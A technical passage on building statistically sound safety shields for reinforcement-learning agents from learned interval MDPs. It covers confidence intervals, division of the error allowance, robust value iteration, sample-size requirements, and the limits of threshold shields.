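One response, used in the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues, is to add up the lower ends of the confidence intervals for the observed next states and assign the remaining probability to the worst possible outcome, which for a shield is a violation. This gives a usable bound for one step but not for long runs. Suppose an action has led to the same safe state in all 1,000 trials. At τ = 0.0125, the lower end for that state is about 0.995, which leaves 0.005 for unseen outcomes. Over a run of 200 such steps, the computed risk of a violation is about 64%, even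 though none has been observed. Reducing it to 10% takes 9,634 trials of each action in each state, and this number grows in proportion to the length of the run.

Methods for learned models therefore usually add an assumption. Galesloot et al. and Suilen et al. assume that the designers know the transition graph. An unseen transition in the graph then gets an interval like any other, and a transition outside the graph has probability zero.

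Omitting a real transition from the graph is a more serious mistake than listing one that does not exist. If a real transition is missing, the model cannot contain the true environment, and premise 3 fails. If the graph lists a nonexistent transition, a Clopper-Pearson interval starting at 0 still contains the true probability, and the extra transition only adds an interval and makes the shield more cautious. Designers who are unsure whether a transition exists should therefore include it. Galesloot and colleagues force every lower end to be at least 0.00000001, which formally excludes a true probability of zero, but a margin that small would hardly affect the computed risk.

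### The minimum-probability test

The other common assumption is a known minimum transition probability p_min, meaning that every transition has probability either zero or at least p_min. Every finite MDP has a smallest nonzero transition probability, so the assumption is only that we know a lower bound on it. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026), which studies when data can show that an agent will reach its target, finds that rare transitions no longer prevent this when such a bound is known. A number of samples that depends only on the number of states, p_min and δ is then enough.

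Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues check whether any transition from a state-action pair has been overlooked by adding up the lower ends of the intervals for all observed next states. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min and the intervals are correct, less than p_min of the probability is left for other next states. An overlooked transition would have a probability of at least p_min, so there cannot be one. The test can fail only if one of the intervals is wrong, and the error allowance already covers that case. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the same test but print the threshold as p_min instead of 1 − p_min. With p_min = 0.01, the printed version would accept a list of next states that leaves almost 99% of the probability unaccounted for.

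Take an action that has always led to the same next state, with p_min = 0.01 and τ = 0.00001, a more realistic value for a model with many transitions. When k = N, the Clopper-Pearson lower end is (τ/2)^(1/N). The test requires

0.000005^(1/N) > 0.99, or N > ln(0.000005) / ln(0.99) ≈ 1,214.5,

so it takes 1,215 samples. With Hoeffding's interval, the same test would take about 61,000.

The test needs many more samples when an action has several common outcomes. If two next states each occur half the time, their intervals are at their widest, and the gaps between the observed frequencies and their lower bounds add up. The sum must be smaller than 0.01, which takes about 195,000 samples even with Clopper-Pearson intervals.

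If the designers know the full set of states, they can avoid this drawback by checking the unseen next states directly. After 1,215 samples, the upper end of the confidence interval for each unseen state's probability is below 0.01. The true probability cannot be positive and below p_min, so if the interval is correct, it must be zero. This argument holds regardless of how the probability is split among the observed outcomes. It also needs no additional error allowance in the unknown-graph setting of Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, who already reserve a share τ for every conceivable transition between two states.

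Two other papers use rules of this kind. *Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation* shows that in a Markov chain (an MDP without choices) with n states, ln(n²/δ)/p_min samples from each state reveal every transition with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 states, δ = 0.05 and p_min = 0.01, that is 1,221 samples per state. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024), the agent tries each action in each state a number of times calculated from p_min and δ, then treats every transition it has not observed as absent.

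Knowing the graph is still far more useful than knowing p_min alone. Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 models, once given only p_min and once also given the number of next states for every action. With both, the interval for the probability of reaching the target was less than 0.1 wide for every model. With p_min alone, the interval for a model of a consensus protocol was 0.17 wide instead of 0.009, and for five models it remained 1 wide, so the algorithm had learned nothing about the probability.

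### Where a value of p_min could come from

The value of p_min has to come from knowledge of how the environment works, not from data. The smallest observed frequency describes only the transitions that have occurred, and the assumption is about those that have not.

Ashok and colleagues give two examples of where p_min can come from. In chemical reaction systems, scientists typically know bounds on the reaction rates. For models written in the language of PRISM, a program that checks properties of probabilistic models, the bound follows from the probabilities in the model's text. A designer can often read p_min off a simulator in the same way. In one gridworld used by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, the chosen action fails with probability 0.1, and one of the four other actions happens at random instead. Each of those four has probability 0.025, so p_min = 0.025 is a valid choice.

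But a designer who can read these numbers already knows most of what they would learn from the samples, and could often write down the graph as well. The assumption is more useful for a simulator that is too complicated to analyse in full but has a known source of randomness. Even then, the bound may be too small to help. If a simulator draws one random number with 53 binary digits per step, every outcome's probability is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, so 2⁻⁵³ is a valid p_min. With that value, the test would need about 10¹⁷ samples for each state-action pair.

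A physical bridge has no text that gives p_min. Engineers may know how often the planks of similar bridges break, but the rarest way a crossing can fail may not be in any record. Choosing a smaller p_min provides a margin of safety, but the number of samples required grows in proportion to 1/p_min. At τ = 0.00001, lowering p_min from 0.01 to 0.001 raises that number from 1,215 to 12,200.

If the chosen p_min is too large, the stated error probability is far too low. Suppose the designers assume p_min = 0.01, but the bridge collapses with a probability of 0.001 per crossing. There is about a 30% chance that none of the 1,215 trials ends in a collapse. If every trial also ends on the far bank, the designers conclude from the test that the far bank is the only possible outcome, with a nominal error probability of 0.00001. The shield then treats the crossing as risk-free. A robot that crosses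 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of being on the bridge when it collapses.

Data can, however, refute either assumption. A single observed transition outside the graph proves that the graph is incomplete. A value of p_min is too large if some transition occurs but the upper end of its confidence interval lies below p_min. For example, one collapse in 2,000 trials gives an upper end of about 0.0075 at τ = 0.00001, which contradicts p_min = 0.01. Designers can run both checks on every new batch of data with almost no extra work, but passing them does not confirm either assumption, because the transitions that matter most are those that have not yet occurred.

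## Dividing the error allowance among state-action pairs

An interval MDP for a realistic environment can contain thousands or millions of confidence intervals, and the guarantee requires all of them to be correct simultaneously. Designers therefore have to divide the error allowance δ among the intervals, giving each a share τ.

### The union bound

Suppose the model has m intervals, and interval i misses its true value with probability at most τᵢ. Count the misses in one data set. The expected count is the sum of the individual miss probabilities, because expected values add up whether or not the events are related. The count is a whole number, so the probability that it is at least one cannot exceed its expected value. This gives the union bound:

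Pr(at least one interval misses) ≤ τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₘ.

When the shares are equal, τ = δ/m and the right-hand side is exactly δ. Galesloot and colleagues use equal shares for their shields, as do Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues.

The union bound does not require the intervals to be independent. This matters because the intervals for one state-action pair come from the same samples and often miss together. On the narrow bridge, every trial ends either in a fall or on the far bank. If the interval for falling misses, the interval for reaching the far bank misses too, and the union bound counts this one error as two.

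Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid the double counting by estimating only one probability for a pair with two outcomes. If the fall probability lies between 0 and 0.21, the other probability must lie between 0.79 and 1. This reduces the number of intervals for the bridges from four to two, raises τ from 0.0125 to 0.025, and lowers the number of trials needed for a Hoeffding half-width of 0.05 from 1,016 to 877. The method works badly with three outcomes because the errors of the first two estimates add up in the third.

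Because a fall is always the worse outcome, the bridge designers can set the lower end of its probability interval to 0 and use all of τ for the upper end, which reduces the number of trials from 877 to 738. In a larger model, the unfavourable end may be the upper or the lower one, as Galesloot and colleagues point out, and designers may not know which until they have the data.

### What more transitions cost

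Putting τ = δ/m into Hoeffding's formula gives the number of samples each pair needs for a half-width η:

N = ln(2m/δ) / (2η²).

The number of transitions appears only inside the logarithm. The table shows the effect for δ = 0.05 and η = 0.05, with two transitions and two intervals for every pair.

| Transitions | Samples per pair | Pairs | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,016 | 2 | 2,032 |
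| 4,000 | 2,397 | 2,000 | 4.8 million |
| 4 million | 3,779 | 2 million | 7.6 billion |

Going from 4 to 4 million transitions multiplies the samples needed per pair by only about 3.7. The total number of samples rises by a factor of about 3.7 million, because there are a million times as many pairs and each needs its own samples.

The logarithm also limits how many extra samples are needed when the transition graph is unknown. In one benchmark of Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, an agent fills a data buffer at a slow or a fast rate, and each step may raise or lower a danger level by one. The safety model has 2,222 states and two actions. If the designers know the graph, each state-action pair has at most three next states, so there are at most 13,332 transitions. If they don't, they must reserve a share of δ for each of about 9.9 million possible transitions. By Hoeffding's formula,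 this raises the number of samples needed per pair by about 50%.

Meggendorfer and colleagues also replace part of the union bound with an exact calculation. If the errors for n different pairs are independent, the probability that all pairs are correct is the product of the individual probabilities, so each pair can have an error probability of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n) instead of δ/n. (Their lemma misprints the required confidence for one pair as a bound for all pairs together.) At δ = 0.05, this is at most 2.6% larger than δ/n, and for millions of pairs it saves less than 0.2% of the samples. The calculation is safe when a simulator supplies a fixed number of samples for each pair. In data from whole runs, the outcome in one state affects how often the agent visits others, which can make the errors dependent. The union bound doesn't require independence, so there is little reason to give it up.

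### Unequal shares

The union bound requires only that the shares sum to at most δ, so designers can give larger shares to state-action pairs that matter more for safety.

In a model with 4 million intervals and δ = 0.05, equal shares give each interval an error probability of 0.0000000125. If a critical pair needs only one interval and that interval gets half of δ instead, its Hoeffding half-width shrinks by about 52%. The other intervals share the remaining half and widen by only about 2%. The gain is smaller for larger critical groups. If 1,000 critical intervals share half of δ, each becomes about 23% narrower than under equal shares.

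Unequal shares are seldom worth the trouble when the designers have a simulator. They could narrow the critical pair's interval by the same amount by drawing 4.3 times as many samples for that pair, and no other interval would widen. Unequal shares are more useful when samples of the critical pair are hard to collect, or when the designers have a fixed log and cannot add to it. However, they cannot make up for a lack of data. If a log contains only three crossings of the wide bridge, an interval given the whole allowance of 0.05 would still have a half-width of 0.78.

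To find the critical pairs, designers can estimate how much each interval's width affects the risk of a run. For a small change, the effect is roughly the product of three quantities: how often a run is expected to use the pair, how much probability can move from one next state to another, and how much the risks of those two states differ. A run crosses the narrow bridge once, and the risks of the river and the far bank differ by 1, so raising the interval's upper end by 0.01 raises the risk of the run by 0.01. In a corridor far from the river, both next states may have the same risk, in which case the interval's width has no effect.

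Meggendorfer and colleagues plan to use stochastic gradient descent to find the pairs where a larger share would help most. They have not yet tested this, and neither of the two shield papers uses unequal shares.

### Why the shares must not depend on the same data

The union bound assumes that interval i misses the true probability with probability at most τᵢ. This holds if the designers choose the share τᵢ before seeing the samples, but it can fail if they choose it afterwards. They would be tempted to give a larger share to an action that looks nearly safe enough, and an action may look safe only because its sample happened to contain fewer unsafe outcomes than expected.

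Suppose there are 100 bridges, each with a true fall probability of 0.15, and the robot tries each one 100 times. The designers pick the bridge with the fewest falls and give it half of δ = 0.05. With that share, a Clopper-Pearson interval lies entirely below 0.15 if the bridge had seven falls or fewer. The chance of this is about 1.2% for a bridge chosen in advance, but the chance that at least one of the 100 bridges had seven falls or fewer is about 71%. The designers would then pick such a bridge, so their model would exclude the true probabilities in at least about 71% of data sets, although the allowance is 5%.

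The designers can safely base the shares on the specification, the transition graph or engineering knowledge. They can also use a first batch of samples, provided that they compute the final intervals only from a second batch. The shares are then fixed before the second batch arrives, so the union bound applies to it as usual, whatever the first batch contains. If the first batch takes 10% of the samples, the intervals become about 5% wider, which is a small loss if the critical interval shrinks by half. Kueffner and colleagues call this "pre-sampling" and leave it for future work.

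### Coarser models and shared parameters

Reducing the number of pairs usually saves many more samples than changing the shares, since every pair needs its own samples. In the data-buffer benchmark, the full environment has 44,440 states, each of which records the danger level, the time and the amount of data in the buffer. The buffer affects the reward but not the danger level, so Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues leave it out of the shield's model, which then has 2,222 states. At 20,000 samples per pair, their largest sample size, this lowers the total from about 1.8 billion samples to 89 million. Each pair's share of δ also becomes larger, but this has a much smaller effect.

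Sharing parameters across states could further reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. In this benchmark, the probability that the danger level rises depends on the action but not on the current level or the time. Designers who knew this could pool samples from different states and estimate only six probabilities, three for each action. Ten samples of each action in each of 2,000 states would give them 20,000 samples per action and a Hoeffding half-width of about 0.012. Without pooling, they would have ten samples per pair and up to 13,332 intervals, each with a half-width of 0.81. Neither of the two shield papers pools samples this way.

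Pooling assumes that the pooled probabilities are equal, and δ does not cover the risk that they differ. Suppose 99 bridges have a fall probability of 0.05 and one rotten bridge has a fall probability of 0.15. With equal numbers of trials on each bridge, the pooled estimate will be close to the average, 0.051. A narrow interval around that estimate will almost certainly exclude the rotten bridge's true value, however many samples the designers collect. They should therefore pool only where they have good reason to think the probabilities are equal.

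An interval MDP also cannot enforce that a shared parameter has the same value in every state. Each state gets the same interval, but the imaginary adversary can choose a different value from it in each one. This can only raise the worst-case risk, so the guarantee still holds. Requiring one common value would give a tighter risk estimate, but it would remove the independence between states that keeps the calculation tractable.

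### One set for the whole distribution

Another approach is to build one set for all the next-state probabilities of a pair. Each pair then needs only one share of δ, however many next states it has.

The L1 ball is the best-known set of this kind. It contains every distribution whose distance from the observed frequencies, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, is at most

√( 2 ln((2ᵏ − 2)/τ) / N ).

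Here k is the number of possible next states and τ is the share for the whole pair. The adversary can move a probability of at most half this distance from safe to dangerous next states. For two next states, that half equals Hoeffding's half-width, so the L1 ball gives the same result as Hoeffding's inequality with one interval for the pair.

With more next states, the choice between separate intervals and an L1 ball depends on how many of those states are dangerous. Suppose an action has 16 next states that occur equally often in 1,000 samples, and the pair's share of the error allowance is 0.00005. If one next state is dangerous, separate intervals let the adversary raise its probability by 0.082, while the L1 ball allows 0.102. If eight are dangerous, the adversary can use all eight intervals at once to raise their combined probability from 0.5 to 1, while the L1 ball still limits the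 increase to 0.102. Designers can merge next states that are already unsafe, but not dangerous states with different risks.

Meggendorfer and colleagues prefer separate intervals. They cite earlier work which found that L1 balls scale poorly with the number of next states, and that it is better to break an action with many next states into a series of steps with two outcomes each. Galesloot and colleagues use L1 balls to define their guarantee about rewards but build the shield from intervals, because standard tools can then compute the worst case efficiently.

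Kueffner and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio set instead. Before each sample, their method uses the earlier samples to predict the probability of each possible next state. After the sample, it divides the predicted probability of the observed state by the probability that each candidate distribution assigns to that state. It multiplies each candidate's ratios over all the samples, and a candidate leaves the set when its product exceeds 1/τ. The chance that this ever happens to the true distribution is at most τ. The set has a complicated shape, but a one-dimensional search finds the worst-case average of the next states' risks.

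Kueffner and colleagues tested this set in statistical model checking, which uses samples to estimate a property of a system, such as the highest probability of reaching a target. They compared 20 methods on benchmark models. On average, the likelihood-ratio set for the whole distribution needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, or 1.1 times excluding one model on which it ran out of time. The same kind of test applied to each transition separately needed 1.5 times as many. Neither of the two shield papers uses such sets.

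### Measured savings

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured several of these improvements in statistical model checking, using 26 benchmark instances with δ = 0.1. Their baseline used equal shares and Hoeffding intervals, and estimated every transition to the same precision. The table gives the factor by which each change reduced the number of samples, and whether either shield paper uses it.

| Change | Average factor | Highest factor | Used in a shield? |
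|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson intervals | 1.28 | 1.44 | Yes |
| One interval for two outcomes | 1.05 | 1.09 | No |
| Independence between pairs | 1.01 | 1.01 | No |
| Merging states that the agent can move between at will | about 1.0 | 1.61 | No |
| Merging two successive steps into one | 1.23 | 2.01 | No |
| All model-based changes, with Wilson intervals | 1.75 | 3.09 | No |
| The same, estimating only what one property needs | 91 | 1,579 | Only as a coarser model |

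The first row understates the benefit for shields, because these calculations assume an observed frequency of one half, where Hoeffding's inequality is tightest.

The average of 91 in the last row, by contrast, overstates the typical gain, because most of it comes from a single Pac-Man instance with a factor of 1,579. The median is only about 5. The gain comes mainly from leaving out transitions that cannot affect the property.

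In a second experiment, Meggendorfer and colleagues applied the baseline to a fixed set of sampled runs, then looked for the smallest subset of those runs that gave their improved method the same precision. Across nine problems, the improved method needed between 2 and 134 times fewer runs, and more than 10 times fewer on six of them. In a small Pac-Man model, it needed 99 runs instead of 1,560 to estimate the probability of a crash. The experiment applied all the improvements together, so it does not show how much each one contributed.

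A shield could not achieve all of these savings, because it has to allow or block individual actions. Merging two steps into one removes the state between them, but the agent still has to choose an action there, and the shield needs an estimate of each option's risk. Leaving out transitions causes a similar problem. Suppose the robot can also cross the river on a ferry that never sinks. The lowest possible risk is then zero, and statistical model checking can establish this without any trials on either bridge. But without trials, both fall probabilities could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the shield would block both bridges and the robot would always have to take the ferry.

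## Worst-case risk on the interval model and the number of samples it needs

Once the intervals are in place, the designers can compute the worst-case risk W(s) of each state s. The equation is the one for an ordinary MDP with one addition, a maximum over all the distributions P that the intervals allow:

W(s) = min over actions a of max over allowed P of Σ P(s′) · W(s′).

As before, W equals 1 in an unsafe state, and the smallest solution is the correct one.

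### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration solves the equation in rounds, starting with a value of 0 for every safe state. In each round, it finds the least favourable distribution for every state-action pair, given the current values, and computes the average risk of the next states under that distribution. The lowest average among a state's actions becomes the state's new value.

The intervals usually allow infinitely many distributions, but a short procedure finds the least favourable one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes it step by step. Suppose an action can lead to three states with current risks of 1, 0.2 and 0.

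| Risk of next state | Estimated probability | Interval | Least favourable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 |

The procedure first assigns each next state the lower end of its probability interval. These lower ends add up to 0.72, and the remaining 0.28 goes to the riskiest states first. The state with risk 1 receives 0.08, which brings it to its upper end. The state with risk 0.2 receives the other 0.20, so the safe state stays at 0.60. The worst-case risk of the action is 0.10 · 1 + 0.30 · 0.2 + 0.60 · 0 = 0.16, compared with 0.09 under the estimated probabilities. No distribution within the intervals gives a higher risk, because any other one shifts probability from a riskier state to a less risky one.

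The probabilities of the dangerous states do not always reach the upper ends of their intervals. If the lower end for the safe state were 0.70, only 0.18 would be left to assign, and the worst-case risk would be 0.14. More evidence that an action usually leads to the safe state can therefore lower its worst-case risk, even if the intervals for the bad outcomes stay the same.

The order of the states can change between rounds, so the procedure has to sort them again each round by their current values (*Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, 2013). Sorting takes little computation, and the calculations for different states are independent within a round. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a software package for interval MDPs, runs these calculations in parallel on graphics processors.

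### Why the result bounds the true risk

If the true probabilities all lie in their intervals, the worst-case risk is at least the true risk in every state. We first show this for runs of limited length, by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, both risks are 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Now suppose the claim holds with h steps left. With h + 1 steps left, the true risk of an action is the average of the next states' true risks, weighted by the true probabilities. Replacing the next states' true risks with their worst-case risks cannot lower this average. Replacing the true probabilities with the least favourable ones cannot lower it either, because the true ones are among the candidates. So every action's worst-case risk is at least its true risk, and the lowest worst-case risk among the actions is at least the lowest true risk. The claim therefore holds for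 runs of any limited length, and in the limit for unlimited runs.

Galesloot and colleagues give their version of the bound for one state at a time, but it holds for every state and action at once whenever all the intervals are correct. The designers therefore do not have to divide δ again among the states.

### Stopping before the values have converged

The proof applies to the exact solution, but a program has to stop after a finite number of rounds. As with ordinary value iteration, its result underestimates that solution.

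The error can be large. Suppose that, in the worst case, a robot on a ledge falls with probability 0.0000005 at each step, reaches safety with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually does one or the other, so its risk of falling is 0.5. The first round of value iteration gives 0.0000005. A program that stops when no value has changed by more than 0.000001 will stop there and report a risk a million times too low.

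Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, report that both PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl use an unsound stopping rule for interval MDPs. Their method gives a valid error bound whenever it stops, and their prototype solves models with a million states in under a minute. Whether stopping early is dangerous also depends on the direction of the error. Galesloot and colleagues compute the probability of success instead of the risk, and if that calculation starts from 0, stopping early understates the agent's safety, which only makes the shield more cautious.

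Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring an inductive upper bound. This is a set of values β(s), equal to 1 in unsafe states, that another round of robust value iteration would not raise anywhere:

min over a of max over allowed P of Σ P(s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s) for every safe state s.

Comparing two runs of the iteration, one from 0 and one from β, shows that β cannot be too low. The run from 0 never exceeds the run from β, because it starts lower and higher risks in the next states never produce a lower average. The run from β never rises above β. The run from 0 converges to the worst-case risk, so the worst-case risk is at most β.

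For the ledge, a guess of 0.51 passes the test because one round lowers it to 0.50999999, while a guess of 0.49 fails because one round raises it to 0.49000001. Plain value iteration would need millions of rounds to get close to 0.5. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) uses this idea for ordinary MDPs. Its method runs standard value iteration, uses the result to guess an upper bound, and then proves the guess correct.

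The iteration can also start from 1 instead of 0. The values then fall, and every round gives an inductive upper bound, so the program can stop at any time. However, the values may stay above the true risk. For example, a robot that can wait on the bank forever has a risk of 0, but each round gives waiting the bank's own value from the previous round, so that value never drops below the risk of crossing. The usual remedy is to first find the states whose outcome is certain and fix their values, as *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does.

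The inductive test also catches mistakes in the software that produced the values. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists programming errors, unsound algorithms, rounding and faulty external solvers as possible causes of wrong results. It also presents a checker for ordinary MDPs that was proved correct with a proof assistant. A shield needs an upper bound on the lowest achievable violation probability, which is the easiest kind of bound to certify because the certificate consists only of the values. For interval MDPs, the checker would also have to carry out the sorting procedure.

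### Independent choices in each state

The worst-case risk can be far above the true risk even if every interval is narrow. One reason is that the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair, a property called rectangularity.

Suppose the robot has to cross two bridges in a row, and a steady wind makes one more dangerous and the other less so. The fall probability is θ on the first bridge and 0.10 − θ on the second, for some unknown θ between 0 and 0.10, so the risk of the whole run is at most 0.10. An interval model only records that each fall probability lies between 0 and 0.10. The adversary can set both to 0.10, which gives a worst-case risk of 1 − 0.90², or 0.19. With a risk limit of p = 0.10, the designers would conclude that the route is unsafe, although it meets the limit for every possible θ.

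A model that kept the link between the bridges would be more accurate but much harder to solve. According to Suilen, Badings and colleagues, evaluating a policy for discounted rewards with convex sets takes polynomial time if only the actions within one state depend on each other, although the best policy may then have to randomise. With dependencies between states, as in the wind example, evaluating a policy is NP-hard.

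The adversary may also choose a different distribution each time the agent returns to the same state. Suilen, Badings and colleagues cite a proof that this does not change the best worst-case reward when choices are independent across state-action pairs, and a similar result for reaching a target in models without actions. In the soundness proof by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, the adversary can react to the whole history, so the bound also covers an environment whose probabilities vary during a run, provided that they stay inside the intervals.

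### Errors that add up over a run

Small errors in each step add up over a long run. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues show this by running the same policy in two models side by side, using the same random outcomes as far as possible. If turning one model's transition distribution into the other's never requires moving more than probability d, the two runs separate with probability at most d at each step. The probability that they separate within H steps is then at most H · d, so the two models' violation probabilities differ by at most H · d.

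*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) gives an example of a robot that has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.65. It can use a fast action, which reaches the goal directly with an estimated probability of 0.78, or a safer action that it has to use twice. Both actions are acceptable if the intervals extend 0.05 on either side of the estimates, but only the fast action is acceptable if they extend 0.1, because the uncertainty affects the other route twice. Wide intervals can therefore rule out a longer route even when it is safer than a short one.

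If a run has no fixed length, the expected number of steps until its outcome is settled replaces H. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues give a general upper limit of n/p_minⁿ on this number, where n is the number of states in the product model and p_min is the smallest transition probability. With only 10 states and p_min = 0.1, the limit is already 100 billion steps. They use it only to bound how much reward may be lost by using a shield. The safety guarantee relies on the worst-case risk computed from the actual intervals, which is usually much less pessimistic. Ashok and colleagues describe a similar gap in statistical model checking. Earlier methods with PAC guarantees for unlimited runs needed more time than the age of the universe even for a handful of states, whereas theirs often gave reasonably precise results within minutes.

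### The number of samples for a long corridor

The effect of the horizon leads directly to a sample requirement. Suppose a run has H steps, each with an observed fall frequency q and an interval of half-width η. In the worst case, the fall probability is q + η at every step, so by the union bound the risk of the run is at most H(q + η). This is within the limit if η ≤ (p − Hq)/H. With Hoeffding's formula, each step then needs

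N = H² · ln(2/τ) / (2(p − Hq)²)

samples. The number grows with the square of the horizon. If every step has its own state, the total grows with the cube.

In a corridor of 100 steps with a fall probability of 0.0005 at each, the true risk of a run is about 0.049, less than half of the limit p = 0.10. Each step has two transitions, one for falling and one for moving on, so there are 200 in all. With δ = 0.05, each interval gets τ = 0.00025. If the observed frequencies equal the true ones, the formula allows a half-width of 0.0005, which requires about 18 million samples per step.

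The union bound slightly overstates the risk. The exact condition is 1 − (1 − q − η)¹⁰⁰ ≤ 0.10, which allows a half-width of about 0.000553. The requirement is then

N = ln(8,000) / (2 · 0.000553²) ≈ 14.7 million

samples per step, or about 1.5 billion for the whole corridor.

Most of this effort is due to Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for a variance of 0.25 when the true variance V is about 0.0005. Bernstein's inequality with the true variance requires

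N = 2 ln(2/τ) · (V + η/3) / η² ≈ 40,000

samples per step, about 370 times fewer. The designers do not know the true variance, but they can do about as well without it. With 20 falls in 40,000 trials, the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.00105, which is just low enough.

The next table covers corridors of different lengths, with the fall probability adjusted to keep the true risk of a run near 0.05.

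| Steps | Fall probability per step | Samples per step, Hoeffding | Samples per step, Bernstein with true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 111,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 14.7 million | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 1.8 billion | 504,000 |

A corridor ten times as long needs more than 100 times as many samples per step with Hoeffding's inequality, but only about 13 times as many with Bernstein's. The variance shrinks along with the probability of a fall, which cancels one of the two factors of H.

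The distance between the true risk and the limit matters just as much. If the designers set p = 0.06 for the 100-step corridor, the half-width shrinks to about 0.00012. Bernstein's inequality then requires about 690,000 samples per step and Hoeffding's about 320 million.

Even 40,000 samples per step, or 4 million in total, is a lot for such a simple corridor. Testing one fixed policy on whole runs takes far less data. Six falls in 120 runs, which contain at most 12,000 steps, would support p = 0.10 at δ = 0.05. The interval model needs more data because its worst case puts all 100 fall probabilities at their upper ends at once, whereas some estimates are too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancel. With 40,000 samples per step, the sum of the 100 estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.0011, while the intervals add a margin of about 0.055, roughly 50 times as much.

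Part of that margin is useful in models with more choices. An agent looking for a rewarding route that the shield permits will tend to find routes whose estimated risks are too low. The errors along such a route do not cancel, because the agent has in effect selected them. The intervals cover this case because they hold for all routes at once.

### When no shield exists

If the worst-case risk of the initial state exceeds p, even the safest policy fails on the interval model, and the designers cannot build a valid shield. The cause may be a dangerous environment or too little data.

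In the corridor, the designers can work out beforehand when the data will be insufficient. The best possible record has no falls at all, and the Clopper-Pearson upper end for each step is then 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N). For the risk of the run to stay within p, each step needs at least

N = H · ln(2/τ) / ln(1/(1 − p))

samples, which is 8,530 for the 100-step corridor. With fewer, no shield can exist even if the robot never falls in any trial. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues met this problem in a slippery version of Pac-Man, where they could not build a shield from the smaller samples.

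To find out whether more data could help, the designers can compute the best-case risk with the same procedure, except that it assigns the remaining probability to the safest states first. If the best-case risk is above p, either some interval is wrong or no policy can meet the limit in the real environment, so further sampling is pointless. If p lies between the best-case and the worst-case risk, the intervals do not yet show whether the limit can be met.

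Suppose the robot has to cross and the narrow bridge is the only way. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the bridge record, 0.012 to 0.132, contains the limit of 0.10, so more trials may make a shield possible. If there were 150 falls in 1,000 trials, the interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.18, entirely above the limit, and the designers should repair the bridge instead.

When the question is open, one can collect more samples and recompute the worst-case risk, as Suilen and colleagues do in their learning method. Repeating this until the result is good enough conflicts with premise 6 unless the intervals remain valid at every recomputation.

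Accepting a larger δ reduces the number of samples only slightly. For the corridor, doubling δ to 0.10 reduces it by about 8%, while raising p to 0.15 reduces it from about 40,000 per step to about 12,000. The designers may choose p after seeing the data, because the event that all the intervals are correct does not depend on p. For instance, they could report the worst-case risk of the initial state as the lowest limit that their data support, though this would not show that users should accept that limit.

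Galesloot and colleagues need more than a low enough risk at the start, because their shield requires at least one acceptable action in every state. A state in which Pac-Man is trapped between two ghosts can easily fail this condition. The agent must still act there, so their program allows the action whose risk is closest to the threshold, along with every action whose risk is within a margin κ of that action's risk. With their usual threshold of 0.2 and κ = 0.05, a state whose best action has a worst-case risk of 0.60 would permit actions with risks of up to 0.65. Their safety theorem assumes that an acceptable action always exists, so it does not cover a shield that uses this fallback.

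## Rules for allowing actions, and whether they limit the risk of a whole run

The worst-case risk of an action is the risk of taking it and then acting as safely as possible. The agent may instead take further risks, so a correct bound for every action does not by itself limit the risk of a whole run. Premise 5 of the guarantee covers the step from bounds on single actions to a bound on the run, and several commonly used rules for allowing actions do not satisfy it.

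### Threshold shields

A threshold shield allows or blocks each action based only on the risk from the current state onward. Galesloot and colleagues use one that allows an action if its worst-case risk is below a threshold θ. They prove in Theorem 1 that, if every state has at least one allowed action, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, an allowed action has a true risk (its risk in the real environment) of at most θ. They call a policy θ-safe if it uses only actions with a true risk of at most θ, and they prove that the policies they learn are θ-safe with the same probability.

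The true risk in this theorem is again the risk of one action followed by the safest possible behaviour. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that they "disregard the past risk for tractability purposes". In effect, the agent may take a risk of up to θ in every state, regardless of the risk it has already taken.

Suppose a robot passes through 20 states in a row. Each state offers a risky action, which causes a fall with probability 0.049, and a safe one, which never causes a fall. Unless the robot falls, both lead to the next state. With θ = 0.05, every risky action passes the test, because a robot that takes one risky action and then only safe ones has a risk of only 0.049. But a robot that takes all 20 risky actions has a 1 − 0.951²⁰, or about 63%, chance of falling. More data would not reduce this risk, since the example already assumes exact probabilities. The example also satisfies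 the feasibility assumption, because every state has a safe action, so that assumption does not prevent the problem.

To see how large the gap can get, define the extra risk of an action as its own risk minus the lowest risk available in that state. For any policy on runs of limited length,

Pr(violation) = risk(s₀) + expected sum of the extra risks of all actions taken,

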